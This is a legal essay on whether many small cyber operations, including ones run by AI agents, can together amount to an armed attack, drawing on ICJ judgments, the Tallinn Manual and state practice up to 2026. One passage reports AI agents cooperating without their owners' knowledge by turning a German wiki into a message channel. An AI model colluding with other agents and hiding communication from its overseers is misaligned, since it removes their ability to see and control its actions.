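The payments shutdown was a single operation that lasted four days. The same government could instead have told its agents to disable one bank for an afternoon, then a port's booking system, then a hospital's records system, and so on for months. Each incident alone would fall clearly below the threshold of armed attack. The adviser would have to decide whether the law lets the cabinet count them as one attack.

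Human hackers can also run a long campaign, but every state has a limited number of skilled ones. AI agents loosen that limit, as the 2026 intrusions in Taiwan and at one software provider's customers showed. An attacker who expects lawyers to judge each operation separately also has a reason to split a large operation into smaller ones.

Lawyers use the term "accumulation of events", or sometimes *Nadelstichtaktik* (German for "needle-prick tactics"), for the argument that many small attacks can together count as one armed attack. Angela Morello, a doctoral researcher at the University of Salzburg, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* (2024) that Portugal and Israel relied on this argument before 1986, and that both claimed they had tolerated minor attacks for a long time.

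### Three judgments that mention accumulation

In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Nicaragua responsible for incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica between 1982 and 1984. For lack of information, the Court found it difficult to say whether they amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack (paragraph 231). It did not decide the point and rejected the American plea of collective self-defence on other grounds. Honduras had complained of aggression, but neither country had told the Court of an armed attack or a request for American help.

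In paragraph 64 of *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice asked whether a missile attack on the tanker *Sea Isle City* was an armed attack on the United States, "either in itself or in combination" with other incidents. The missile hit the tanker in October 1987 and injured six of its crew. The United States also relied on the mining of two other ships, alleged shots at its helicopters, and an Iranian vessel that it said it had caught laying mines. The Court discounted the incidents one by one. One of the mined ships did not fly an American flag, no persuasive evidence supported the alleged shots at the helicopters, and nothing showed that Iran had aimed the mines at the United States in particular. "Even taken cumulatively", and leaving aside whether Iran was responsible, the incidents did not seem to the Court to be an armed attack on the United States.

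Counting attacks together does not remove the need to attribute them to a state, as the ICJ held in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Uganda had sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo, citing cross-border raids by a rebel group, the ADF, as justification. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* points out that the Court accepted that a series of attacks on Uganda had taken place. But the Court held in paragraph 146 that even if the attacks were "cumulative in character", they were not attributable to the Congo.

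The Court has therefore never found an armed attack by adding incidents together, but it has never ruled out a state doing so, and its wording suggests that the judges thought it possible. The Columbia Undergraduate Law Review's *Force by Other Means* goes further. It relies on the legal scholar Michael McLaughlin, who reads *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* as requiring that the incidents be linked in cause and time and together pass a minimum level of severity. These conditions are sensible, but the relevant paragraphs of the two judgments don't state them.

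The same article cites Article 15 of the Articles on State Responsibility for support, under which a series of acts can together breach an obligation. Article 15 covers acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful", and the International Law Commission had in mind prohibitions such as those on genocide and apartheid, which concern systematic conduct. The ban on force does not obviously work that way, because a single bombing breaches it. Even if Article 15 applied, it would show only that the series was unlawful, not that it was an armed attack.

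### The Tallinn conditions and the positions of governments

The Tallinn experts agreed on clearer conditions, which Schmitt and Pakkam quote. The same originator, or several acting in concert, must have carried out the incidents. The incidents must be related and together have the scale and effects of an armed attack. If there is "convincing evidence" that these conditions are met, a state has grounds for treating the incidents as a "composite armed attack". The table compares the Tallinn test with two national positions, NATO's statement, and the rule in Graham.

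| Source | What a state may add up | Who must be behind it | What the total must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn Manual (2017) | Related smaller incidents | One originator, or several acting in concert | The scale and effects of an armed attack |
| France (2019) | Coordinated cyberattacks | One entity, or several acting in concert | "A sufficient threshold of gravity" |
| Singapore (2021) | A series or combination of cyberattacks, with or without physical attacks | One actor, or several acting in concert | The level of an armed attack |
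| NATO (2023) | A "cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" | Not stated | The level of an armed attack, case by case |
| Graham (2024) | Uses of force that form "a pattern of ongoing armed activity" | Not stated in the rule | Invasion or hostile intrusion, casualties, or significant physical damage |

Defense One (2021) lists the United Kingdom with France as a supporter of accumulation. But the British statement it quotes says that a "wider pattern of cyber activities" might together be an internationally wrongful act that justifies a response. A wrongful act can justify countermeasures, but the statement does not say that a pattern can be an armed attack.

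NATO's wording has become slightly firmer. At Brussels in 2021, the allies' leaders said that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might amount to an armed attack in certain circumstances. In their 2023 Vilnius communiqué, they dropped "significant" and said that a "single or cumulative set" of such activities could reach that level and lead them to invoke Article 5, the mutual defence clause. Schmitt and Pakkam consider the Vilnius text the most important statement on accumulation because so many states endorsed it. It is also the least specific, since it doesn't specify who must be responsible or how the activities must be connected.

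Brigadier-General Paul Ducheine of NATO's defence college writes in *The "Aggregated" Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (Lieber Institute, August 2026) that, in NATO's view, cyber operations and hybrid operations, which mix military and other means, could each reach the level of an armed attack. He treats invoking Article 5 over a series of small operations as something the allies have yet to do, and sets his example in 2031.

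### Whether the operations have a common originator

Unconnected attackers can use the same AI model, so two intrusions that share one may have nothing else in common. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States had no fragments of the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*, so it tried to identify the type of missile from fragments found after similar incidents. The Court called the evidence about the other missiles "suggestive, but no more". A shared AI model is even weaker evidence of who launched an operation.

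More persuasive evidence would include one customer account behind several intrusions, a single instruction naming several targets, or status reports all sent to the same operator. Repetition can also help. According to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2024), participants thought it might be easier to tie a hacking group to a state that seemed to use it repeatedly than to one that had used it once.

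Several attackers can count as one if they act in concert. Ducheine suggests that a common goal, or a coordinated campaign under some kind of unified command, could show that they do. Unified command is good evidence, but a common goal is much weaker, because two governments may both want to damage the same rival without ever having spoken. Ducheine compares a network of hackers and state agencies to the Warsaw Pact. If the forces of two Pact members had crossed into West Germany, NATO would probably have held all the members responsible. But the Pact was a formal alliance with a joint command, and a victim state would have to prove that a loose network had anything similar.

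Agents could also cooperate without their owners' knowledge, as some did in 2026 when they turned a German wiki into a message channel. If two governments' agents began to share information this way, it would be hard to say that the governments were acting in concert, because that implies some agreement between them. That would change if the governments found out and let it continue.

Having the same attacker is not enough to count operations as one attack if they harmed different countries. *Force by Other Means* treats the operations of Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, as one campaign. They included attacks on Ukraine's power grid, Georgian government systems, French elections and the 2018 Winter Olympics. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court did not count an attack on a ship under another flag as an attack on the United States, so Ukraine could not easily count harm done to France as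 part of an attack on Ukraine.

Ducheine would let allies combine such harm because NATO already treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. But collective self-defence requires an armed attack, and ten incidents that are each too small do not necessarily amount to one because they hit ten different members.

### Related incidents and the gaps between them

Incidents can be related even if an AI agent picks its targets one after another, with no plan beyond finding the next weak system. A handbook that Ducheine cites uses a common purpose of "destabilizing the victim State or exacting political concessions from it" as a criterion, and the relevant purpose is that of the people who launched the agent. If they told it to disrupt a named country's economy, everything it did to carry out that order counts together.

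The answer is different if criminals told an AI agent to extort money from any poorly protected company it could find, and twenty of the victims happened to be in one country. Those incidents have the same cause, but they were not directed at a state. Espionage is harder to classify. Suppose an intelligence service's AI agents were meant to copy data but kept crashing the systems they entered. The first few crashes look like accidents, which Graham would not count. If the service learns of the crashes and leaves the agents running, later ones look more deliberate.

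No source sets a limit on how far apart the incidents may be. The series in *Oil Platforms* lasted about three months and the one in *Nicaragua* lasted three years, and the Court did not object to the interval in either case. Graham's word "ongoing" suggests that the campaign must still be under way. When agents complete operations within hours, a gap of several months between incidents is a reason to suspect that one campaign has ended and another has begun, unless investigators can show that the same instruction was in force throughout.

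The amount of harm also depends on timing. If AI agents shut down a country's banks one at a time over a year, customers can use another bank each time, but if the agents shut them all down in the same week, customers have no bank to pay through. The total hours of downtime could be the same in both cases, so the adviser should measure the loss to the country as a whole.

### What goes into the total

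Counting many small operations as one attack increases the amount of harm but does not change its kind. A lawyer who thinks that only injury or physical damage can make an armed attack will not find one in a thousand outages that cause neither. Counting operations together can help the victim of purely digital disruption only on the broader reading, which also covers non-physical harm.

There is also disagreement about whether each incident must itself be a use of force. Graham allows a state to add up only "uses of force", whereas the Tallinn experts speak more loosely of smaller incidents. Morello observes that in conventional conflicts states have used accumulation to treat several uses of force as one armed attack. In cyberspace they seem willing to apply it to operations that would not traditionally have counted as force. Under Graham's wording, a series of afternoon outages at single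 banks would probably be excluded. Graham's rule is the safer one for an adviser to follow, because there is little precedent for finding an armed attack in a series made up entirely of acts that did not breach Article 2(4).

Failed attempts raise a further problem, because even a missile that misses may be an armed attack. In October and November 2023, the United States struck facilities in Syria after a series of attacks on its personnel that its Defense Department called unsuccessful. The United States stressed how frequent the attacks had been, but it does not recognise a gravity threshold, so it had less need to count them as one attack.

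Agents can make thousands of attempts at almost no cost, and many are only searches for a way in. If every attempt counted toward the total, any country with extensive internet connections could claim an armed attack within weeks. The adviser should include a failed attempt only if investigators can show what damage it was about to do. The other failed attempts are still useful as evidence of a pattern. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States argued that Iran's earlier conduct added to the gravity of each attack and reinforced the need to act. This is a more modest claim than that the incidents formed one attack.

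### The danger of a permanent licence for force

Rival states interfere with each other's networks all the time. If old incidents never drop out of the total, a government that keeps count will eventually have enough to claim an armed attack. It can then choose when to strike, even if the incident it responds to is trivial. Its rival will probably have a list of its own, so both could claim to be acting in self-defence. Morello notes that states have used accumulation to justify retaliation and disproportionate force. A legal argument published in JUSTICE in 2025 would allow a state fighting terrorism to take "all required measures" to avoid any future attack from the same source.

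Defenders of accumulation can again point to the requirements of necessity and proportionality, which O'Meara (2025), in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*, says determine what states may do to defend themselves. In paragraph 147, the Court observed that Uganda's seizure of airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from the border did not seem proportionate or necessary, even measured against the whole series of raids. Morello doubts that force could be a proportionate or necessary answer to brief, reversible disruption.

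This reply is only partly convincing, because a continuing campaign weakens both limits. Each new incident suggests that another will follow, which makes force look more necessary, and as the incidents add up, more force looks proportionate. Some participants in the Estonian workshops held that a state may not act in self-defence without information pointing to further attacks. Others answered that a state can rarely be sure that no further attack is coming.

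There is still good reason to keep the doctrine, because without it a state could avoid the threshold by splitting what would plainly be an armed attack into smaller operations. That suggests a reasonable limit: the adviser should ask whether the combined harm would have been an armed attack if one operation had caused it, and should leave out incidents from a campaign that has clearly ended.

### Records to keep from the first incident

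A government has to start keeping records at the first incident, before it knows whether there will be a second. The records should show when each service stopped and resumed, who depended on it, and what else was out of action at the time. Investigators should preserve the original logs and the attackers' files, and promptly ask any AI company involved not to delete the operator's instructions.

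Engineers should write their statements within days. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court refused to rely on a Kuwaiti officer's description of the missile's flight, given ten years after the event. He had seen neither the launch nor the impact, and the Arabic version of his statement omitted the direction of flight, which the English version gave.

Each incident needs its own evidence of who was responsible and why this country was the target, since the Court removed poorly supported incidents before it considered the total. Press reports will not make up for missing evidence. The United States cited several shipping and defence publications that blamed Iran, and the Court answered that numerous reports may all derive from one source. A dozen news sites can likewise repeat a single security firm's findings.

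The government should also keep a record of its own reactions. The Court noted that Uganda had not reported the relevant events to the Security Council in August and early September 1998, and in *Nicaragua* it treated the alleged victims' behaviour as evidence of whether they believed that an armed attack had occurred. A government can protest to the responsible state after each incident, brief its allies in confidence, and say in general terms that it regards the incidents as connected, all without publishing its intelligence. If it stays silent through thirty incidents and announces an armed attack after the next one, other states will ask why its position changed.

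## Checking the answer against how states have reacted

Under the working rule, the payments shutdown is not an armed attack. The adviser should test that conclusion against real incidents, because how governments respond to hostile operations is evidence of what they think the law allows. If victim states had regularly claimed a right of self-defence after outages that killed no one, the working rule would be too strict.

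Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf*, examined eleven cyber operations to see whether states were accepting the Tallinn Manual's rules. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to do so, and that governments differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. They also thought that a growing need for coordinated responses might make states view the rules more favourably. That prediction has partly come true. Schmitt and Pakkam find that national positions tend to rely on the Manual, but governments seldom mention its rules on force when they respond to actual operations.

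One of the episodes Efrony and Shany discuss is fairly close to the payments case. Between late 2011 and mid-2013, hackers flooded the websites of 46 American financial institutions with traffic, at times locking hundreds of thousands of customers out of their online accounts. In 2016 the United States charged seven Iranians, who it said had worked for bodies sponsored by the Revolutionary Guard. The attorney general promised not to let any nation "sabotage American financial institutions", and a senior prosecutor spoke of "calculated attacks". But they were announcing a criminal case, and the United States did not claim a right of self-defence. The banks could still move money, however, so the harm was smaller than it would be if the network that clears payments shut down.

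### Operations from 2007 to 2022

The table sets out the best-known earlier cases. None of them is known to have killed anyone directly.

| Incident | Effect | Suspected attacker | Public description | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | About three weeks of disruption to government, bank and news websites | Russia, though Estonia could not prove it | The defence minister compared it to closing the country's ports | Filtered foreign traffic, sought allies' help, opened a criminal investigation |
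| Stuxnet, Iran, 2010 | Damage to about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | The United States and Israel, which have not admitted it | Iran made no public claim of an armed attack | Replaced the machines |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 and 2016 | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours; a year later, part of Kyiv for about an hour | Russia | Ukraine treated both as part of Russia's wider campaign against it | Restored power by hand, investigated |
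| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion of damage worldwide, on a White House estimate | Russian military intelligence | The United States called it reckless; Britain spoke of disregard for Ukraine's sovereignty | Joint accusation, American sanctions |
| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems disabled; 5,800 German wind turbines without remote monitoring | Russia | The European Union condemned malicious and irresponsible behaviour | Joint accusation |
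| Costa Rica, 2022 | 27 public bodies affected; tax and customs systems down for weeks | Conti, a criminal group | The president said the country was at war | Declared a national emergency, refused to pay |
| Albania, 2022 | Online government services offline, data destroyed and leaked | Iran, which denied it | The prime minister called it aggression | Broke off diplomatic relations |

Estonia's comparison with closed ports could have become a legal argument, because the 1974 Definition of Aggression lists blockade as an act of aggression, but Estonia did not pursue it. Schmitt and Pakkam recall that government lawyers had no ready answer when asked whether the operation was a use of force or an armed attack, or whether NATO's mutual defence clause applied. The Tallinn experts later agreed that the operation had not been serious enough to count as an armed attack.

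Efrony and Shany note that the experts split over whether the scale and effects of Stuxnet were sufficient for an armed attack. Some thought they were, because of the damage to the centrifuges. Iran did not claim self-defence, though significant physical damage counts even on the narrow reading. This suggests that unclear law on lost services is not the only reason states stay silent.

Ukraine's failure to claim a right of self-defence on the basis of the power cuts is weak evidence of where the threshold lies. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, so the two states were already in an armed conflict when the power cuts happened, and Ukraine did not need them to give it that right. For Ukraine, the same is true of the Viasat operation, because it began about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion. But Germany was not at war with anyone, and neither were most of the countries whose companies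 lost money to NotPetya. Their decision to speak of irresponsible behaviour, without mentioning Article 2(4), is better evidence of how governments treat such harm in peacetime.

Costa Rica's president, Rodrigo Chaves, used the most dramatic language, but the attackers he accused were criminals. His declaration of emergency gave the government extra powers under domestic law and was not a claim of a right to use force abroad. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948.

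Albania came closer than any other government to treating a cyber operation that killed no one as an armed attack. In July 2022 hackers disabled the online portal through which Albanians obtained most public services. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama said an investigation had proved Iran responsible. He gave Iran's diplomats 24 hours to leave and called this proportionate to the gravity of what Iran had done. His government considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5, which applies only to an armed attack, but decided not to. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry.

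Expelling diplomats is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, so Albania did not need to call the operation "aggression" to justify it. But Albania also considered invoking Article 5, which suggests it thought it could argue that the article covered an operation that killed no one. It may have doubted that its allies would agree.

### Damaged equipment in Poland

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They damaged the devices that let grid operators monitor and control the wind and solar farms remotely, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software stopped the attackers from wiping the computers, and nobody lost power or heat in any of the attacks.

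Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the evidence pointed to groups linked to the Russian intelligence services. Investigators disagreed about which service was responsible. Poland's national computer emergency team connected the attackers' infrastructure to a group that others associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Researchers at the security company ESET suspected Sandworm, the Russian military unit blamed for the Ukrainian power cuts. The disagreement does not affect attribution in law, because the FSB and the military are both organs of the Russian state.

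The emergency team compared the operation to deliberate arson, which is a crime, so the comparison did not commit Poland to any view of the UN Charter. The government promised stronger defences and tighter cybersecurity law. It did not publicly call the operation a use of force, although it had a reasonable argument for doing so because the attackers had disabled physical equipment.

Poland's reaction is among the most useful for the adviser, because Poland was not a party to an armed conflict with Russia and had recently responded to a different kind of incident that also killed nobody. In September 2025, after Russian drones entered its airspace, Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which an ally may do whenever it feels threatened. It made no such public request about the energy sites, even though an attacker had tried to disable a heating plant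 in midwinter.

If that attempt had succeeded and the heat had stayed off for long, the attackers could have expected people to die. To count that averted harm, Poland would have had to show how long the outage would have lasted and that the attackers meant to cause it. The damage that did occur, to control devices at some 30 small sites with no interruption of supply, is well short of the working rule's "significant physical destruction".

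### The blackout during the raid on Caracas

Five days after the Polish attack, much of Caracas lost power as American forces arrived to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said that a "certain expertise we have" had turned off the city's lights. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed Cyber Command among the organisations whose "effects" had cleared the way. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that neither man said what Cyber Command had done.

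Cyber operations may not have been the main cause of the blackout. RUSI describes a combination of jamming and graphite bombs, which disable electrical grids, possibly alongside cyber operations. Reports of physical damage at substations also suggest that conventional weapons were used. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *Operation Absolute Resolve* also think several military elements contributed. Venezuela's grid had been failing for years, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of an attack from those of neglect.

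The technical dispute matters less to the adviser than the setting, because the blackout was part of an armed raid that, according to Venezuelan officials, killed at least 80 people. Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* concludes that the raid as a whole clearly violated Article 2(4) and started an international armed conflict. The Trump administration called the raid a law enforcement operation. Nobody had to decide whether the blackout alone would have been a use of force, so the case is a poor precedent for a blackout that kills no one.

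Just Security applies the American view of the thresholds to the United States' own raid. If every unlawful use of force is an armed attack, as the United States holds, the raid gave Venezuela a right to respond with necessary and proportionate force. On the majority view, Venezuela would also have had to show that the raid was grave enough, which would not have been difficult given the number of deaths.

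A smaller incident a few weeks earlier is a cleaner test. In December 2025 a cyberattack took down the website of PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, and reportedly suspended oil cargo deliveries. American forces had seized a PDVSA tanker the week before. The company publicly blamed the US government, but RUSI says independent experts have not confirmed this. If the accusation was right, a state used a cyber operation to interrupt another state's main export without killing anyone. The much larger dispute over the raid soon drew attention away from this one.

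Maduro had made a graver accusation in 2019, when a blackout affected at least 18 of Venezuela's states and reportedly led to 26 deaths. He blamed an American "cyber-attack" on the electrical and telecommunications systems. Most experts blamed decaying equipment and a fire that destroyed transmission lines. According to RUSI, Maduro asked Venezuela's supreme court to investigate the opposition leader for sabotage, a domestic remedy for what he had described as an attack by a foreign military.

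### The British power plant

In July 2026 hackers shut down a small British power plant for four days, the same length as the imagined payments shutdown. The Sunday Telegraph revealed the incident in August. According to The National, the suspects are CyberAv3ngers, a group that the United States links to the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

The effect on the country was negligible. Paganini (2026), in *UK Power Plant Disabled for Four Days by Iran-Linked Hackers*, cites a government source who described the site as "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". The plant was so small that its owner had no legal duty to report cyber activity. This may explain why, according to The Irish Times, the National Cyber Security Centre was said to have received no reports of outages from regulated power stations. Other reports, however, say that the centre knew of the attack.

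The official statements did not name Iran or describe the shutdown as a use of force, an armed attack or even a breach of international law. The energy department called it "an incident impacting a small-scale energy generator" and said that it had never put the wider system at risk. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, said that the government had briefed the heads of energy companies and shared further advice, according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026).

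Britain may not have been at peace with Iran at the time. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February. Britain let American aircraft fly what it called defensive missions from British bases but refused to help with offensive ones. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had declared any base used against Iran a legitimate target. Lawyers disagree about how much help makes a state a party to someone else's war. If hosting those missions was enough, wartime rules already applied between the two countries, and the incident at the plant is a weak precedent for peacetime. If it was not, the incident is a peacetime case, but so minor that lawyers would clearly put it below the threshold.

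### The American water utilities

Starting on 26 July 2026, hackers interfered with the equipment that American towns use to run their water systems remotely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and a few in other states, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). CBS News reported a dozen or more affected states in *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, observed activity against more than 100 systems that month, according to CPO Magazine, but that figure includes systems that were targeted without losing service.

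Some places came close to running out of water. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that an operator in Braham, Minnesota, arrived one Monday to find that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. A water tower saved one town's supply, according to the Associated Press story *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026). The water utility in Clayton County, Georgia, which serves 300,000 people, was probably the largest to suffer visible effects. It lost pressure and told customers to boil their water, but restored service within hours, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal*.

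American officials gave conflicting accounts of who was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that the intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definitive conclusion. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a CISA memo to the water industry mentioned Iran without offering evidence that it had carried out the attacks. On 31 July President Trump said, "I don't think there was an Iranian cyberattack." He blamed Minnesota and called its government grossly incompetent. When CyberScoop asked for clarification, the White House referred reporters back to his remarks (CyberScoop, 2026).

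The president's denial is hard to reconcile with his own government's warnings. In April, the Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI and other agencies announced that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting equipment at water utilities (EPA, 2026). *Trump blames Minnesota for water systems cyber attack* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2026) cites another warning, issued by CISA on 22 July, days before the attacks began. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* argues that the choice of target and the hackers' methods both point to Iran, which had attacked Israeli water systems in 2020 and 2023 and a Pennsylvania utility in 2023. Even so, no American agency had formally blamed Iran by 13 August, according to GZERO Media (2026).

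None of the official statements reported in those weeks called the attacks a use of force or an armed attack. The obvious reason here is that a government can hardly invoke self-defence against a country its own president has just cleared. If the United States ever relied on the water attacks to justify force, Iran's lawyers would surely quote the president's denial.

The war further weakens the case as a precedent. Gizmodo dates it from 28 February, when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American forces were already fighting Iran by July, so Washington did not need to decide whether the stopped pumps gave it a new right to use force. Iran could argue that it was the victim of the original armed attack and that anything it did in return was self-defence. That argument would not free it from the rules of war, which give civilian water supplies special protection.

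### Damaged cables and a lost drone

Governments can be just as reluctant to call an incident an armed attack when the means are physical. On 25 December 2024 a tanker, the *Eagle S*, is thought to have dragged its anchor across Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. The cable was out of service for about six months. Finnish police boarded the ship, and prosecutors charged its captain and two officers, but in October 2025 a Helsinki court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. NATO increased its patrols in the Baltic. Many politicians suspected Russia, but neither Finland nor Estonia said that it had suffered an armed attack.

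The Baltic cases resemble the cyber ones. The damage was expensive but hurt nobody, spare capacity prevented blackouts, and investigators could not show that a state had ordered it. This suggests that states have stayed silent on the law more because the effects were small and attribution was doubtful than because computers were involved.

In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The drone was unmanned, so nobody died, and Iran's responsibility was not in doubt. The two governments disagreed about whether the drone had been in Iranian airspace. Iran told the Security Council that it had acted under Article 51. President Trump ordered air strikes and then called them off, saying that about 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. According to RUSI, he reportedly authorised Cyber Command to attack Iranian intelligence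 instead.

In January 2020 the United States wrote to the Security Council to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Its letter listed the destruction of the drone as "an armed attack", which shows that at least one government will use the term for an incident without casualties. But the United States has the lowest threshold of any government, and the letter placed the drone in a series of incidents. The United States also made the formal claim seven months after the drone was destroyed, once it had used force and had to defend doing so.

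### Whether any state has claimed self-defence over a bloodless cyber operation

Lawyers often say that no state has ever invoked self-defence in response to a cyber operation that killed nobody. This is easier to check than most claims about secret conflicts, because Article 51 requires states to report measures taken in self-defence to the Security Council immediately. No publicly known report relies on a non-lethal cyber operation alone.

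There are four possible counterexamples. Albania considered invoking collective self-defence but did not invoke it. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza. It said that Hamas hackers had been working there and that it had already stopped their operation by technical means. But Israel and Hamas were exchanging heavy fire that weekend, and people had died on both sides, so Israel was choosing a target in an existing conflict and did not need the hacking as a reason to start one. The American cyber operation of June 2019 was a response to a missile. Venezuela accused the United States of a deadly operation, and its reported response was a domestic investigation.

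The claim therefore stands, as long as it keeps the word "alone". States have mentioned cyber operations during wars and wider disputes, but none is known to have claimed a right to use force based solely on a cyber operation that caused no casualties.

Covert responses do not appear in the Security Council's records. A government that answers a cyber operation with one of its own may regard its response as self-defence, as a countermeasure or as something that needs no justification, and it has no wish to say which in a public letter. *A sliding scale of secrecy* uses the series of cyberattacks that Iran and Israel exchanged in 2020 and 2021 to examine why attackers and victims publicise some operations and conceal others. A legal claim may exist in a classified file, but it cannot persuade other states to accept a new reading of the Charter if they never see it.

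### Explaining the silence

Most of these operations were too small to count as armed attacks. Those against the British plant, the Polish wind farms and the Estonian websites would fail any serious test, so the governments had no grounds to claim self-defence. Paganini reports that Britain's cyber security agency handled more than 200 attacks on critical infrastructure in a single year, which is too many for a government to consider self-defence after each one.

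In the more serious cases, doubt about the law probably mattered in Estonia, where the questions were new. It is a less convincing explanation for later years. By the time the United States and Britain accused Russia over NotPetya, in February 2018, lawyers had been arguing about the thresholds for a decade and both editions of the Tallinn Manual were in print. A government that stays silent may still have an opinion. Efrony and Shany cite the 2014 testimony of Admiral Michael Rogers, then the nominee to lead US Cyber Command, that the American criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified. He also expected other nations to apply different definitions of force. An article in Lawfare describes silence or ambiguity as the deliberate policy of influential states.

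Weak attribution explains the restrained response in Estonia and helps to explain the one in Minnesota. It does not explain the cases of NotPetya, Viasat and Albania, where governments publicly and confidently named the responsible state. Accusing a state requires less proof than bombing it, so some of these governments may have been sure enough to make an accusation but not to use force. But they also did not call the operations unlawful uses of force, which they could have done without threatening anyone.

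Fear of escalation has better support. During the attacks on American banks, U.S. officials considered hacking into the attackers' network in Iran, judged it too provocative, and asked more than a hundred countries to help block the traffic. In 2019 the president chose a cyber operation over air strikes that he expected to kill people. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026) reports a growing body of research in which cyber operations proved far less escalatory than early warnings assumed. The fear may still be reasonable, because victims in the conflicts studied almost never claimed a right to use force. The research therefore can't show how an adversary would react if a victim did.

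Secrecy is harder to assess as a reason for silence, because governments that keep quiet to protect secrets do not say so. Publishing a detailed legal case may reveal how the victim traced the attack. RUSI makes a similar point about attackers, who risk losing access to a network if they disclose that they have used it. Governments with large cyber forces must also consider their own operations. If the United States declared that disabling a foreign power grid is always an armed attack, its adversaries could cite the declaration against it if Cyber Command later helped cause a blackout.

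The drone letter illustrates a simpler explanation for the missing claims of self-defence. A government needs the term "armed attack" when it wants to justify force. Albania wanted to expel diplomats, Britain wanted to warn energy companies and the United States wanted to prosecute hackers, and none of them needed Article 51 for that. On this account, governments are usually silent about the law because they have already decided not to use force. This does not explain why they also avoid the lesser label, "use of force", which commits them to nothing. The most plausible reason is that they want to keep their own options open, but the evidence is thin.

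### How much the silence counts as law

The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on custom, which Efrony and Shany use in their study, accept a state's failure to react as evidence of its legal views only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government that does not know who attacked it may not be in a position to react, and one for which the loss of a power plant is negligible has no pressing reason to.

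Self-defence is also a right, not a duty, so a state that declines to use force after an attack has not accepted that force would have been illegal. Supporters of the broad reading can therefore argue that the record does not contradict them. Their opponents can answer that no state has claimed this right in nearly twenty years of serious cyber operations, so no practice supports it, and that the states proposing it have offered only hypothetical examples.

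Both views are right about the incidents so far, but the decisive case has not occurred. No state is known to have used cyber means alone to shut down another state's essential services for weeks in peacetime. Costa Rica's tax and customs systems were down for about that long, but the suspects were criminals, and no government established that a state had directed them. The incidents therefore confirm the lower end of the working rule but do not test its contested middle.

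The payments shutdown belongs at the lower end. It is larger in scale than the attacks on American banks and the outages in Minnesota, but it broke less than Stuxnet did. If the cabinet claimed self-defence, it would probably be the first government to do so over a cyber operation that hurt nobody.

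## Choosing a response the law allows

The cabinet has no right to answer the payments shutdown with force, but it can respond in other ways. International law recognises four kinds of response: retorsion, countermeasures, the plea of necessity and self-defence. NATO members' published positions accept all four, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. The last three excuse conduct that would otherwise be illegal, so a government relying on any of them must show that it has met the conditions.

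### Retorsion

States can always respond with retorsion, as Albania did when it expelled Iran's diplomats, because retorsion breaks no rule. In December 2016 the United States expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions over hacking intended to interfere with its presidential election. Schmitt classes both steps as retorsion. A joint public accusation is also retorsion. In July 2025, for example, NATO (2025) condemned Russia's malicious cyber activities after Estonia, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had attributed operations to Russian military intelligence.

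A government has to check its treaties before it calls a measure retorsion. It can usually cut voluntary aid whenever it likes. But if a treaty gives the other country's airlines landing rights, cancelling those rights is a breach, and the government would have to justify it as a countermeasure.

In the payments case, the cabinet could expel diplomats and bar the officials it holds responsible from entering the country. If it blamed the wrong state, it would be embarrassed but would not have acted illegally. However, a government willing to stop another country's payments for four days has probably already accepted that some of its diplomats may be expelled.

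### Countermeasures

A countermeasure breaks an obligation to a state that has broken the law. Its only lawful purpose is to make that state stop or repair its breach, not to punish it. In 1978, for example, France prevented the American airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. In response, the United States moved to bar Air France's flights between Paris and Los Angeles, and an arbitral tribunal found that this was not clearly disproportionate.

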